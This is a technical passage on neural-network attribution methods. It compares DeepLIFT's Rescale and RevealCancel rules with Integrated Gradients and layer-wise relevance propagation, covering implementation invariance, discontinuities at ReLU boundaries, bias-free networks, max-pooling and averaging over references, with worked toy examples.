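For a single neuron the two methods are identical. Suppose a neuron computes y = f(z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias. When the inputs move in a straight line from their reference values to their actual values, z moves steadily from z0 to z, so the average slope of f along the way is the Rescale multiplier. IG therefore gives input i

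wᵢΔxᵢ × (f(z) − f(z0)) / (z − z0)

and this is the same as its DeepLIFT contribution.

The result extends to any network with one layer of nonlinearities followed by a weighted sum. IG is linear, so its attributions for the network are the weighted sum of its attributions for the individual neurons, and DeepLIFT combines the neurons' contributions with the same weights. Two such networks that compute the same function therefore get the same DeepLIFT attributions. A counterexample needs at least two layers of nonlinearities, which f and g have.

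In a deeper network, Rescale amounts to applying IG one layer at a time. It treats each layer's activations as if they moved in a straight line from their values on the reference to their values on the input, though their real path may bend. In g, the two inner activations move from (0, 0) to (0, 1/3) while x₁ is below its threshold, and then to (2, 1). DeepLIFT replaces this path with a straight line from (0, 0) to (2, 1), along which the outer pre-activation rises steadily from 0 to 1.

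If the bend at the input (1, 1/3) is the whole cause of the disagreement, splitting the line there should make the attributions agree. One can run DeepLIFT from (0, 0) to (1, 1/3), run it again from (1, 1/3), now the reference, to (3, 1), and add the results. On the first segment, the outer unit's output stays at 0, so both attributions are 0. On the second, its pre-activation rises from −1/3 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is ¾. The inner multipliers are both 1, and the inputs change by 2 and 2/3. The total attributions are ¾ × 2 = 1.5 and −¾ × 2/3 = −0.5, the same as IG's.

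Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT was usually a good approximation of Integrated Gradients on trained networks. Sarpong and Commey address exact agreement, writing that Rescale "converges to Integrated Gradients in the limit of small input increments". Whether this is true depends on which quantity becomes small.

The statement is correct in the limit where the input approaches a fixed reference. In a network of smooth nonlinearities, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients (IG) both approach the gradient multiplied by the input difference. In a ReLU network, the two agree exactly when the input is close enough to the reference, because no unit switches on or off partway between the two points and every hidden value therefore changes linearly. IG may be undefined if the line between the points runs along a kink.

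If the reference and the input can both move, DeepLIFT and IG can disagree even when the two points are close together. For network g, take the reference (1 − t, 0) and the input (1 + 2t, t), where t is a small positive number. This is the original example scaled by t around the point (1, 0). DeepLIFT gives 2t and −t, while IG gives 1.5t and −0.5t. Both attributions of x₁ shrink to zero as t does, but DeepLIFT's is always a third larger.

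The statement also holds if "small increments" means dividing a long line into many short steps, running DeepLIFT on each step and adding up the results. In a ReLU network, only the steps that contain a bend can give a different answer from IG, and their share of the total shrinks as the steps get shorter. This requires one backward pass per step, so DeepLIFT loses its main advantage over IG, which is speed. In ordinary use, with a black image or a shuffled DNA sequence as the reference, the difference from the input is not small in any of these senses.

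### Relevance propagation and transformers

DeepLIFT shares this weakness with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older family of methods. LRP divides the output itself, rather than its change from a reference, among the neurons of each earlier layer in turn. Sundararajan and colleagues report that LRP gives the same attributions as DeepLIFT at (3, 1): 1.5 and −0.5 for f, and 2 and −1 for g.

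These figures depend on the version of LRP, which here divides each neuron's output in proportion to its inputs' contributions and leaves the bias out of the proportions. Another version, ε-LRP, includes the bias, and Ancona and colleagues prove that it equals gradient × input in a ReLU network. It gives 3 and −1 for both f and g, so it satisfies implementation invariance here but not completeness. Evidently, a method can pass the invariance test and still have the faults that DeepLIFT was designed to fix.

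Rewiring a network can also move attributions to parts of an image that have no effect on the prediction. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) shows this with VGG19, an image classifier, set up so that some regions of the image are disconnected from the output. The experiment inserts an extra layer in which two neurons carry signals from the disconnected regions. The signals cancel in the next layer, so the function stays the same. But the version of LRP tested, the z⁺ rule, passes relevance only to neurons that contribute positively. It therefore passes relevance to only one of the two neurons, and most of the attribution moves to the disconnected regions.

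The Rescale rule would avoid this error if the two added neurons were exact copies with opposite outgoing weights. Their multipliers would be equal, and their contributions would cancel because the rule keeps the signs of contributions.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a violation that does not involve ReLUs. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, multiply computed quantities in their attention layers, which combine information from different parts of a text. AttnLRP, a recent version of LRP for transformers, divides the relevance of a product equally between its two factors, so the relevance each factor receives in a longer product depends on how the network groups the factors.

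Their simplest example is x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. If the network computes (x₁x₂)x₃, then x₃ gets 12 and the product x₁x₂ gets 12, which x₁ and x₂ share equally. If it computes x₁(x₂x₃), then x₁ gets 12 and the other two get 6 each. Regrouping the product doubles the attribution of x₁ and halves that of x₃, although the function is unchanged.

DeepLIFT's 2016 rule for products, which uses the average of each factor's values at the reference and the input, has the same problem. With a reference of (0, 0, 0), the attributions are again 6, 6 and 12 for one grouping and 12, 6 and 6 for the other. IG gives 8 to each feature however the network groups them. As in g, the attributions differ because DeepLIFT treats the intermediate product x₁x₂ as rising steadily from 0 to 6, while along IG's line it is 6α², which rises slowly at first and then faster.

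You and colleagues then tested whether the effect also occurs in a trained network. They built two small attention networks without the softmax step that normally comes between the two multiplications, so the order of multiplication did not affect the output. The networks had the same weights and classified shrunken MNIST digits with about 85% accuracy. For each image, the researchers correlated the two networks' attributions. The average correlation was 1.0 for IG and 0.79 for AttnLRP.

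The maps differed, but a correlation of 0.79 means they were still broadly similar. The experiment also relies on leaving out the softmax. In an ordinary transformer, the softmax prevents regrouping of the multiplications, and You and colleagues conclude only that such networks may also violate the axiom.

IG's perfect score did not make it a good predictor of what happens when someone deletes a feature. You and colleagues compared each method with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one feature is removed. In the digit networks the correlation was −0.37 for IG and close to zero for AttnLRP. They ran a similar comparison on BERT, a language model, using two collections of film reviews:

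| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| IG | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |

CP-LRP is a version of LRP that treats the attention weights as constants. You et al. conclude that implementation invariance is necessary but not sufficient for a good attribution method. The results support "not sufficient" only if leave-one-out is a fair standard. Leave-one-out depends only on the function, but it can miss features that matter when the output is saturated. You et al. also acknowledge that masking a word may produce inputs unlike those the model was trained on. Still, a correlation of zero on whole reviews is hard to explain by saturation alone, and even when a method is invariant, it is clearly still necessary to check what it measures.

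### Arguments for and against the axiom

Sundararajan and colleagues use attribution in its ordinary sense of assigning credit or blame for an output to the input features. That definition does not refer to the network's internal design. They also argue that chance differences in training should not affect the explanation.

Networks f and g are a clear case, since they are two settings of the same architecture. The inner bias for x₁ is 0 in f and −1 in g, and the outer bias is −1 in f and 0 in g. There is also a continuous range of networks between them:

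ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − b) − (1 − b) − ReLU(x₂)), with b anywhere from 0 to 1

Setting b = 0 gives f and b = 1 gives g. The earlier proof works for every b in between, with the two cases now being x₁ ≥ b and x₁ < b, so all these networks compute the same function. Their DeepLIFT attributions at (3, 1) are (3 − b)/(2 − b) for x₁ and −1/(2 − b) for x₂:

| b | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (network f) | 1.5 | −0.5 |
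| 0.5 | 1.67 | −0.67 |
| 1 (network g) | 2 | −1 |

If the training loss depends only on the network's outputs, it is the same for every b, so there is no basis in the data for preferring one value over another. The value of b after training depends on the initial weights and other incidental details of the training run. Someone who retrained the model and saw the attribution of x₁ rise from 1.5 to 2 might conclude that the model now relied more on x₁, although its output had not changed for any input.

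*Explaining Explanations* (2020), which extends IG to measure interactions between features, similarly argues that without the axiom, attributions may reflect unimportant aspects of a model's structure instead of its decision surface. Later work has kept the axiom as a standard requirement. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), which adapts IG to features that cause one another, proves that its method satisfies the axiom, provided both models are explained with the same set-up, including the same assumed causal relations. The comparison of f and g meets the analogous condition for DeepLIFT, because both networks use the reference (0, 0) and the same rules.

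Mechanistic interpretability, however, tries to explain the internal procedure a network follows as well as the function it computes, and two networks can reach the same output by different procedures. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the vision scientist David Marr's three levels of analysis: what a system computes (computational), the procedure it follows (algorithmic), and how its parts carry out that procedure (implementation). Networks f and g are identical at the computational level but differ at the other two.

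This distinction suggests a defence of DeepLIFT, because its two pairs of attributions correspond to different procedures. In g, the threshold reduces x₁'s contribution from 3 to 2 before it reaches the outer unit, where x₂ contributes −1. The outer unit passes on their sum unchanged, so the attributions are 2 and −1. In f, x₁ contributes 3 and x₂ contributes −1, and the outer unit then subtracts 1 from their sum of 2. The Rescale rule spreads this loss over both features by halving their contributions, to 1.5 and −0.5. The threshold therefore affects only x₁'s attribution in g but both attributions in f, which is a fair description of how each network works.

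This defence is weakened by the fact that nobody could recover the procedure from the attributions. A reader cannot tell from the numbers 2 and −1 that x₁ has its own threshold, and a different function could produce the same numbers. To understand the computation, a user would also need the contributions of the hidden neurons, which DeepLIFT calculates on the way back to the input. The opposite extreme is a complete record of every number the network computes. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* calls such a record the "straightforward explanation" and notes that it is always available but usually neither concise nor illuminating.

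The case for the axiom seems stronger when attributions cover only the input features. Most people who read a heatmap want to know what the prediction depends on, and they can't separate the effect of the network's wiring from the effect of the features. The violation matters most when someone compares attributions between networks, for example before and after retraining, and less when the explanation concerns one fixed network and the user also examines its hidden layers.

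Rewriting a network in a standard form before explaining it, known as canonization, can remove some violations. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (Pahde, 2023) describes this approach for batch normalisation layers, which rescale and shift activations. Many explanation methods have no proper rule for these layers. Canonization merges them into neighbouring weighted sums without changing the network's function.

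Merging the layers leaves DeepLIFT's attributions unchanged, so DeepLIFT does not need this repair. After training, batch normalisation only multiplies by a constant and adds another. Under the Linear rule, the multiplying constants combine just as the weights do, and the added constants cancel. The difference between f and g is harder to remove by standardising the networks. Moving the 1 from one side of an inner ReLU to the other changes that unit's contribution to the next layer whenever x₁ < 1, and the networks remain equivalent only because the outer ReLU removes the change. A program that merges layers one pair at a time would not detect this equivalence, and even if it did, choosing one value of b over another would still require a reason.

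## Locating jumps at activation boundaries

Two papers seem to disagree about whether DeepLIFT's attributions can jump. Shrikumar and colleagues claim that DeepLIFT avoids the jumps that biases cause in gradient × input. Sengupta and colleagues state in Proposition 59 that DeepLIFT is stable "away from activation-boundary transitions", but the proposition does not cover an input that crosses a boundary.

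In a ReLU network under the Rescale rule, an attribution can jump at a unit's activation boundary only if the unit's pre-activation on the reference, z0, is also zero. This follows from the rule by a short calculation. For example, the attributions for network f never jump, while those for network g jump by 2 at the input (3, 2).

### The ReLU multiplier near the boundary

The Rescale multiplier of a ReLU is m(z) = (ReLU(z) − ReLU(z0)) / (z − z0). Its behaviour near z = 0 depends on the sign of z0:

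- If z0 is negative, m is 0 for z ≤ 0 and z / (z + |z0|) for z > 0. The second expression falls to 0 as z falls to 0, so the two pieces meet. Its slope is |z0| / (z + |z0|)², which is largest at the boundary, where it equals 1/|z0|.
- If z0 is positive, m is 1 for z ≥ 0 and z0 / (z0 + |z|) for z < 0. The pieces meet at 1, and the steepest slope is again 1/|z0|.
- If z0 is zero, m is z/z = 1 for z > 0 and 0/z = 0 for z < 0. The multiplier jumps from 0 to 1, and at z = 0 it is undefined.

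The closer z0 is to zero, the more the continuous cases resemble the jump:

| z | z0 = −1 | z0 = −0.1 | z0 = −0.01 | z0 = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1 |

The multiplier reaches ½ when z is as far above zero as z0 is below it. Swapping z and z0 doesn't change the formula, so as a function of both numbers it is discontinuous only at z = z0 = 0.

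### From one unit to a whole network

DeepLIFT computes attributions by only adding and multiplying weights, multipliers and input differences. Pre-activations in a ReLU network vary continuously with the input, so if no unit has a z0 of exactly zero, every multiplier does too. The attributions are therefore continuous, even at inputs on a boundary.

In both f and g, the outer unit reaches its boundary at (3, 2). Its pre-activation on the reference (0, 0) is −1 in f and 0 in g. On either side of the boundary, the attributions for x₁ and x₂ are:

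| Input | Output | DeepLIFT on f | DeepLIFT on g | IG on f or g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1.9) | 0.1 | 0.27, −0.17 | 2, −1.9 | 0.27, −0.17 |
| (3, 1.99) | 0.01 | 0.03, −0.02 | 2, −1.99 | 0.03, −0.02 |
| (3, 2.1) | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

At (3, 1.9), the outer pre-activation is 0.1 in both networks. In f, it has risen by 1.1 from the reference, so the multiplier is 0.1/1.1 = 1/11 and the attributions are 3/11 ≈ 0.27 and −1.9/11 ≈ −0.17. In g, it has risen by only 0.1, all of it above zero, so the multiplier is 1 and the attributions are the inner units' full contributions, 2 and −1.9. At (3, 2.1), the outer unit is off in both networks, so both attributions are zero in each network. IG agrees with DeepLIFT on f because the outer unit is on for the last eleventh of the line from (0, 0) to (3, 1.9).

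The sudden changes in g cancel, so the two attributions always add up to the output, and checking completeness would not reveal the jump. Gradient × input attributions don't always add up to the output. At (3, 1.99) they are 3 and −1.99, which total 1.01 for an output of 0.01. The excess of 1 comes from the bias, and DeepLIFT removes that part of the jump. Shrikumar and colleagues' claim is literally correct, since they mention only discontinuities "caused by bias terms", but the division of credit can still jump.

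A unit with z0 = 0 does not always cause a jump. Both inner units of f have z0 = 0, because they receive x₁ and x₂ directly and the reference is (0, 0). As x₂ passes zero, its unit's multiplier jumps from 0 to 1, but the attribution stays continuous because DeepLIFT multiplies this value by x₂, which is zero there. A jump occurs only if the unit's inputs have moved away from their reference values and cancelled each other. At (3, 2) in g, the contributions to the outer unit are 2 and −2, and these are the sizes of the jumps. At (12, 11), they are 11 and −11.

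Jumps in different units can also cancel. In ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z), which equals z, one unit switches on exactly when the other switches off, so the combined multiplier is always 1. The candidates for jumps are units whose pre-activation is close to zero in both forward runs, even though their inputs have changed a lot.

"Close to zero" matters as much in practice as "exactly zero". In the networks between f and g, which subtract b at the inner unit for x₁ and 1 − b at the outer unit, the outer unit's z0 is −(1 − b). The attribution of x₁ is:

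| b | Outer z0 | At (3, 2.1) | At (3, 1.99) | At (3, 1.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (network f) | −1 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.19 | 1.05 |
| 0.99 | −0.01 | 0 | 1.005 | 1.83 |
| 1 (network g) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

With b = 0.99 the attributions are continuous, but changing x₂ by 0.2 can still move the attribution of x₁ from 0 to 1.83. Training rarely leaves z0 at exactly zero in a layer with biases, but values close to zero must be common. If the reference pre-activations of 10,000 units were spread evenly between −1 and 1, about 100 would be within 0.01 of zero. Each of these units would usually affect only a small part of the total.

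One measure of continuity is the largest ratio, over all pairs of inputs, of the total absolute change in the attributions to the distance between the inputs. For f, the ratio is 2.2 between (3, 1.9) and (3, 2.1) and 2.5 between (3, 1.99) and (3, 2.01). For g, the ratios for the same pairs are 19.5 and 199.5. Testing every pair is impossible in a real network, but one can test increasingly close pairs around an input where a jump is suspected. If the ratio levels off, the attributions are steep but continuous. If it keeps growing in inverse proportion to the distance, they probably jump.

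### What Proposition 59 proves

Proposition 59 concerns small changes to the input, to the network's weights, and to the random noise in the input. (It also includes a separate claim that DeepLIFT mishandles redundant features.) For changes to the input, the attributions must be locally Lipschitz, a stricter condition than continuity, which means they can change by at most a constant multiple of the change in the input.

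The proof takes an input x strictly inside an activation region, so a small enough change to x switches no unit. Within the region, the network is a linear function plus a constant. Sengupta and colleagues infer that DeepLIFT propagates the change in output "through fixed local multipliers", so the attributions equal M(x − x0), where x0 is the reference input and M is a constant matrix. Moving the input by δ changes the attributions by Mδ, whose length is at most the norm of M times the length of δ. The other two parts of the proof rely on the same formula.

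However, the multipliers are not fixed. In network f, all three units are on at (3, 1) and stay on if x₂ drops to 0.5. The outer unit's pre-activation rises from 1 to 1.5, and its multiplier rises from 1/2 to 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. The attributions change from 1.5 and −0.5 to 1.8 and −0.3. If the multipliers had kept their old values, the attributions would be 1.5 and −0.25, which sum to 1.25, although the output is 1.5. The proof's bound also fails, because the pair of attributions moves by 0.36, more than the maximum of ½ × 0.5 = 0.25.

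Unlike a gradient, a Rescale multiplier can vary within an activation region, so treating it as constant there is a mistake. When a unit is on in one run and off in the other, its multiplier also depends on how far z is from z0. The formula with a constant M is correct if the input and the reference lie in the same region, since every multiplier is then 0 or 1. It is also correct if z0 is zero at every unit.

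The proposition's conclusion holds, but it needs a different proof. Inside a region, a multiplier that varies is a ratio whose denominator stays away from zero, so it changes smoothly and the attributions are locally Lipschitz, with a constant that allows for the change in the multipliers. The restriction to inputs away from boundaries is stricter than necessary for most networks. For example, the attributions for f are also locally Lipschitz at (3, 2), which is on the boundary of f's outer unit.

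The same is true of small changes to the weights. Because the multiplier formula is symmetric in z and z0, a change in the weights that moves z0 through zero causes no jump unless z is also zero. In the table for different values of b, the attribution of x₁ at (3, 1.9) rises steeply but continuously to 2 as b approaches 1.

Sengupta and colleagues also mark IG as stable, based on a proposition that assumes the network's gradient is locally Lipschitz. A ReLU network doesn't meet this assumption because its gradient changes abruptly at activation boundaries. They therefore judge DeepLIFT on piecewise-linear networks and IG on smooth ones, so their table doesn't show that IG is the steadier method on a ReLU network.

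### Ties, and when Integrated Gradients jumps

One ReLU is enough to make both methods jump. The smaller of two numbers can be written as

min(i₁, i₂) = i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂)

With reference (0, 0), the ReLU's z0 is zero. At (1, 1.01) the ReLU is off, so i₁ gets an attribution of 1 and i₂ gets 0. At (1.01, 1) the ReLU is on and its multiplier is 1. The direct path contributes 1.01 to i₁'s attribution and the path through the ReLU subtracts 1.01, so i₁ gets 0 and i₂ gets 1. The output is 1 at both inputs, but the entire attribution moves from i₁ to i₂.

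Shrikumar and colleagues use this example to show that Rescale can hide that both inputs matter, and note that IG does the same. Their RevealCancel rule gives each input half the credit. At the tie, (1, 1), the multiplier is 0/0, so the result depends on the slope used by the software. A slope of 0 gives all the credit to i₁, and a slope of 1 gives it all to i₂.

IG jumps here because the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) runs along the tie, so a slight move of the input can put a whole stretch of the line on one side or the other. If the line only crossed a kink, the same move would shift the crossing point slightly and barely change the average gradient. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, use this to prove that IG can fail to be Lipschitz on networks with ReLU or max functions. Their example is |y₁ − y₂| with reference (0, 0). The attribution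 of y₁ is −1 at (1, 1 + ε/2) and 1 at (1, 1 − ε/2). The gap is 2 however small ε is, even though the output is ε/2 at both inputs.

They also prove a limit on how much IG's attributions can change in smooth networks. Suppose the slope of the output with respect to feature i never exceeds M in size, and the gradient changes by at most L times any change in the input. Then IG's attribution for that feature changes by at most (M + ½L × the feature's range) times the change in the input. This limit loosens as the network gets closer to having kinks, because L grows.

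Smooth nonlinearities help DeepLIFT in a similar way. For a smooth function, the Rescale multiplier is the average slope between z0 and z, which is continuous for every z0. It changes by at most half the function's largest second derivative per unit of z. For the SiLU, the largest second derivative is ½, so the multiplier changes by at most ¼ per unit of z. For a ReLU, it can change at a rate of up to 1/|z0|, which grows without limit as z0 approaches 0.

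In a network with a single layer of nonlinearities, Rescale and IG are identical, so they jump at the same inputs. In a deeper network either can jump where the other does not. In g, DeepLIFT jumps and IG does not. For the opposite case, take the network

ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂ − 1) + ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂))

with reference (0, 0). The pre-activations on the reference are −1, −1 and 1 for the inner units and 1 for the outer unit, so none is zero and DeepLIFT is continuous. Near (3, 3), the attributions of x₁ and x₂ are:

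| Input | Output | DeepLIFT | IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3.01, 3) | 0.01 | 1.51, −2.50 | 1.51, −2.50 |
| (3, 3.01) | 0 | 1.49, −2.49 | −0.50, −0.50 |

The output is 1 at the reference and falls to 0 early on the line to the input because of the third inner unit. Once both features exceed 1, the outer pre-activation is x₁ − x₂, so its boundary is x₁ = x₂, and the last two thirds of the line run almost exactly along it. The outer unit is on for that whole stretch if x₁ is slightly larger than x₂, and off if x₁ is slightly smaller. This stretch does not affect DeepLIFT's attributions, because DeepLIFT uses only the outer unit's values at the two ends, which are 1 and about 0. Disregarding the route between reference and input makes DeepLIFT steadier here, although it also makes DeepLIFT violate implementation invariance on f and g.

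### Networks without biases

In a ReLU network with no biases and an all-zero reference, every z0 is zero and DeepLIFT reduces to gradient × input. This follows from Proposition 3 of Ancona and colleagues. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) prove in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* that IG also reduces to gradient × input under the same conditions.

Their proof uses the fact that multiplying the input of such a network by a positive number α multiplies the output by α:

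F(αx) = αF(x)

Differentiating both sides with respect to xᵢ shows that the gradient at αx equals the gradient at x. The gradient is therefore constant along the line from zero to the input, so its average is the gradient at the input, and IG equals gradient × input. The result also holds for average-pooling layers, max-pooling layers, and leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative numbers by a small factor instead of replacing them with zero.

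DeepLIFT equals IG on bias-free ReLU networks, so two such networks that compute the same function get the same DeepLIFT attributions, and implementation invariance holds. Both faults of gradient × input also disappear, because the output cannot flatten out or cross a threshold on the way from zero to the input. Networks f and g don't contradict this, because both have a bias of −1.

But jumps can now occur at any unit's boundary. The formula for min(i₁, i₂) has no biases, yet all the credit still switches from one input to the other at i₁ = i₂. Biases cause gradient × input to jump in the thresholding example, but in DeepLIFT they prevent jumps by keeping the reference pre-activations away from zero. The proof of Proposition 59 is also correct for these networks, because the multipliers are fixed within each region, and its exception for boundaries is necessary.

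In a bias-free network, attributions can jump only when pixels change relative to one another. Making an image slightly darker or brighter scales all the pixels by the same factor, so no unit switches and the attributions scale by that factor too.

Hesse and colleagues removed the biases for speed, so that one backward pass would give the exact IG attributions. They trained three image classifiers with and without biases on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and measured how often the correct label was among the network's top five. They also measured the average relative difference between gradient × input and a numerical approximation of IG:

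| Network | Top-5 accuracy with biases | Without biases | Difference from IG with biases | Without biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

Removing the biases lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points. This may not hold for every network, and a bias-free network always outputs zero for an all-zero input. Removing the biases is reasonable for someone who wants attributions that satisfy IG's axioms and take little compute, but it is a poor choice for someone who mainly worries that similar inputs get different explanations.

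### Max-pooling

Many image classifiers contain max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood. Shrikumar and colleagues leave open how DeepLIFT should handle max operations, beyond using the gradient. The gradient gives all the credit to the largest input, so the attributions jump where two inputs tie for largest, as in the earlier example of max(x₁, x₂).

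Using the gradient can also break completeness. Suppose one neuron's activation rises from 0 on the reference to 2.01 on the input, while another's rises from 1 to 2. The maximum rises by only 1.01, but the gradient rule attributes 2.01 to the first neuron. The error disappears if the same neuron has the larger activation in both runs or if the two reference activations are equal.

An alternative is to write the maximum as max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b) and apply the Rescale rule. In the example, the ReLU's pre-activation goes from −1 to 0.01, so its multiplier is about 0.01. The first neuron gets 0.02 and the second gets 0.99, which add up to the correct change of 1.01. If the activations on the input are 2 and 2.01 instead, the contributions are 0 and 1.01, so there is no jump.

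This works only if the two neurons have different activations on the reference. Convolutional networks apply the same weights at every position, so on common references, such as an all-black image or a DNA reference with the same letter frequencies at every position, each filter has the same activation everywhere except near the edges. Max-pooling compares neighbouring activations of one filter. Away from the edges, these are equal on the reference, so the ReLU's z0 is exactly zero. This is probably the most common way for an exact zero to arise in a trained network with biases.

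How much a jump at a max-pooling layer matters depends on the size of the region being pooled. If a layer early in the network pools over two-by-two squares, a jump moves credit to an adjacent position, which someone looking at a heatmap might not notice. If a layer takes the maximum over a whole DNA sequence that contains two equally strong copies of a motif, a tiny change could move all of that filter's credit from one copy to the other. One solution is to replace max-pooling with convolutions that move more than one pixel at a time. Shrikumar and colleagues did this in their MNIST classifier, and accuracy did not drop.

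### Averaging over many references

A jump requires the reference to lie on a unit's boundary, so using several references can weaken it. In min(i₁, i₂), the references (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.2) lie on opposite sides of the tie. The Rescale attributions of i₁ and i₂ are:

| Reference | At (1.01, 1) | At (1, 1.01) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0) | 0, 1 | 0.04, 0.96 |
| (0, 0.2) | 0.96, 0.04 | 1, 0 |
| Average of the two | 0.48, 0.52 | 0.52, 0.48 |
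| (0, 0) | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The average barely changes at the tie, and it gives each input about half the credit, which is more sensible than giving all of it to one input. Adding (0, 0) as a third reference brings back a jump of one third. With N references, a reference that lies exactly on a boundary contributes its jump divided by N. As long as any reference lies on the boundary, averaging over a finite number of references shrinks the jump but does not remove it.

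Near jumps shrink for the same reason. They occur at the same input, where z = 0, but only the references with z0 close to zero contribute a steep change. If the references resemble one another, their z0 values will be similar and averaging will help little. Shuffled sequences and real examples therefore work better than slightly different shades of black, and they also break exact ties in max-pooling layers.

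Shrikumar and colleagues average over shuffled DNA sequences, but they do not present this as a cure for jumps. DeepSHAP and expected gradients make averaging over references standard. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes DeepSHAP as extending DeepLIFT from a single reference to a distribution of references, as expected gradients does for IG. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that the averaged form of IG keeps its axioms in adapted form; for example, the attributions sum to the output minus the average output on the references. They do not examine whether averaging restores continuity, but by the argument about lines, only references whose line to the input runs along a kink can contribute a jump.

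Averaging over 20 references makes DeepLIFT about as slow as IG with one reference and 20 points on the line. It can also introduce a new source of instability. Shuffled references are made from the input sequence, so a sequence and a variant that differs by one letter will usually get different references. Some of the difference between their attributions then comes from the shuffling. Using the same set of references for both inputs avoids this.

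## Treating positive and negative contributions separately: the RevealCancel rule

Shrikumar and colleagues introduced the RevealCancel rule as an alternative to the Rescale rule for neurons in which positive and negative inputs cancel. With a single reference, it gives each input of min(i₁, i₂) exactly half the credit, whereas averaging over references on both sides of the tie gives each about half.

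For the unit ReLU(x₁ − x₂) with reference (0, 0) and input (3, 4), x₁ raises the pre-activation by 3 and x₂ lowers it by 4, so the unit stays off. Rescale uses only the total change, and because the output is unchanged, it gives both inputs zero attribution. But the inputs' effects cancel each other, and without x₂ the activation would have been 3. RevealCancel gives x₁ an attribution of 1.5 and x₂ −1.5.

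### The formulas

The rule first sorts the inputs' contributions to the pre-activation, wᵢΔxᵢ, by sign. The positive ones add up to Δz⁺ and the negative ones to Δz⁻. It then works out how much each group changes the neuron's activation y = f(z), both when the other group is absent and when it is present, and averages the two:

Δy⁺ = ½[f(z0 + Δz⁺) − f(z0)] + ½[f(z0 + Δz⁻ + Δz⁺) − f(z0 + Δz⁻)]

Δy⁻ = ½[f(z0 + Δz⁻) − f(z0)] + ½[f(z0 + Δz⁺ + Δz⁻) − f(z0 + Δz⁺)]

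Each group gets its own multiplier, m⁺ = Δy⁺/Δz⁺ and m⁻ = Δy⁻/Δz⁻. Adding the formulas for Δy⁺ and Δy⁻ cancels the terms that involve only one group and leaves f(z) − f(z0), so the rule is complete at every neuron.

For ReLU(x₁ − x₂) at (3, 4), Δz⁺ is 3, Δz⁻ is −4 and z0 is 0. ReLU equals 3 at z0 + Δz⁺ and 0 at z0, z0 + Δz⁻ and z0 + Δz⁺ + Δz⁻, so Δy⁺ = ½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 1.5 and Δy⁻ = ½ × 0 + ½ × (−3) = −1.5. The multipliers Δy⁺/Δz⁺ and Δy⁻/Δz⁻ are 0.5 and 0.375.

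If all contributions have the same sign, one group is empty and the other gets the ordinary Rescale multiplier. This is true of the saturation and thresholding examples, so RevealCancel solves both the same way Rescale does. The two rules also agree at a ReLU that is on at all four points in the formulas, or off at all four. They can differ only if the ReLU's kink lies between z0 + Δz⁻ and z0 + Δz⁺.

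In a deeper network, each hidden neuron passes on a positive and a negative part of its difference-from-reference, and the backward pass carries a multiplier for each. The next weighted sum puts both parts in the same group, chosen by the sign of the neuron's whole contribution. Having two multipliers makes the rule awkward to program. kundajelab notes that overriding the slope of each nonlinearity, which is enough for Rescale, does not easily work for RevealCancel. Several libraries leave the rule out.

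### Shapley values with two players

The Shapley values used earlier to check network f come from game theory, where they divide a joint result among players who join one at a time. Two players can join in two orders, so each player's value is the average of the changes it makes to the result in those orders. Each RevealCancel formula averages two such changes, with the positive and negative groups as the players and f(z) as the result. Shrikumar and colleagues present the rule as a better approximation of Shapley values than Rescale.

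*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) treats Rescale and RevealCancel as cases of a "k-partition approximation". This method sorts a neuron's inputs into k groups, computes exact Shapley values for the groups, and divides each group's value among its members in proportion to their contributions to the pre-activation. Rescale uses one group and RevealCancel uses two. More groups would bring the result closer to the inputs' own Shapley values, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with k.

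Within a group, the proportional division can still differ from the Shapley values. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) with reference (0, 0) and input (2, 1), both contributions are positive, so RevealCancel and Rescale give the same attributions, 1.33 and 0.67. The Shapley values are 1.5 and 0.5, because x₂ has no effect if it is added first and raises the output by 1 if it is added second.

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, use a Taylor series to compare the two rules. At a smooth nonlinearity, Rescale divides a term that involves several inputs among them according to their powers. RevealCancel splits any term that involves both the positive and the negative group equally between the two groups, and uses the powers only to divide each group's share among its own inputs.

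RevealCancel is closer than Rescale to the Shapley values in some cases but not in others. Suppose a and c are positive contributions and b is a negative one. For a term in a²b, RevealCancel assigns half to a and half to b, as the Shapley value does, while Rescale assigns two thirds to a and one third to b. For a term in acb, Rescale matches the Shapley value by assigning a third to each contribution, while RevealCancel assigns a quarter to a, a quarter to c and half to b.

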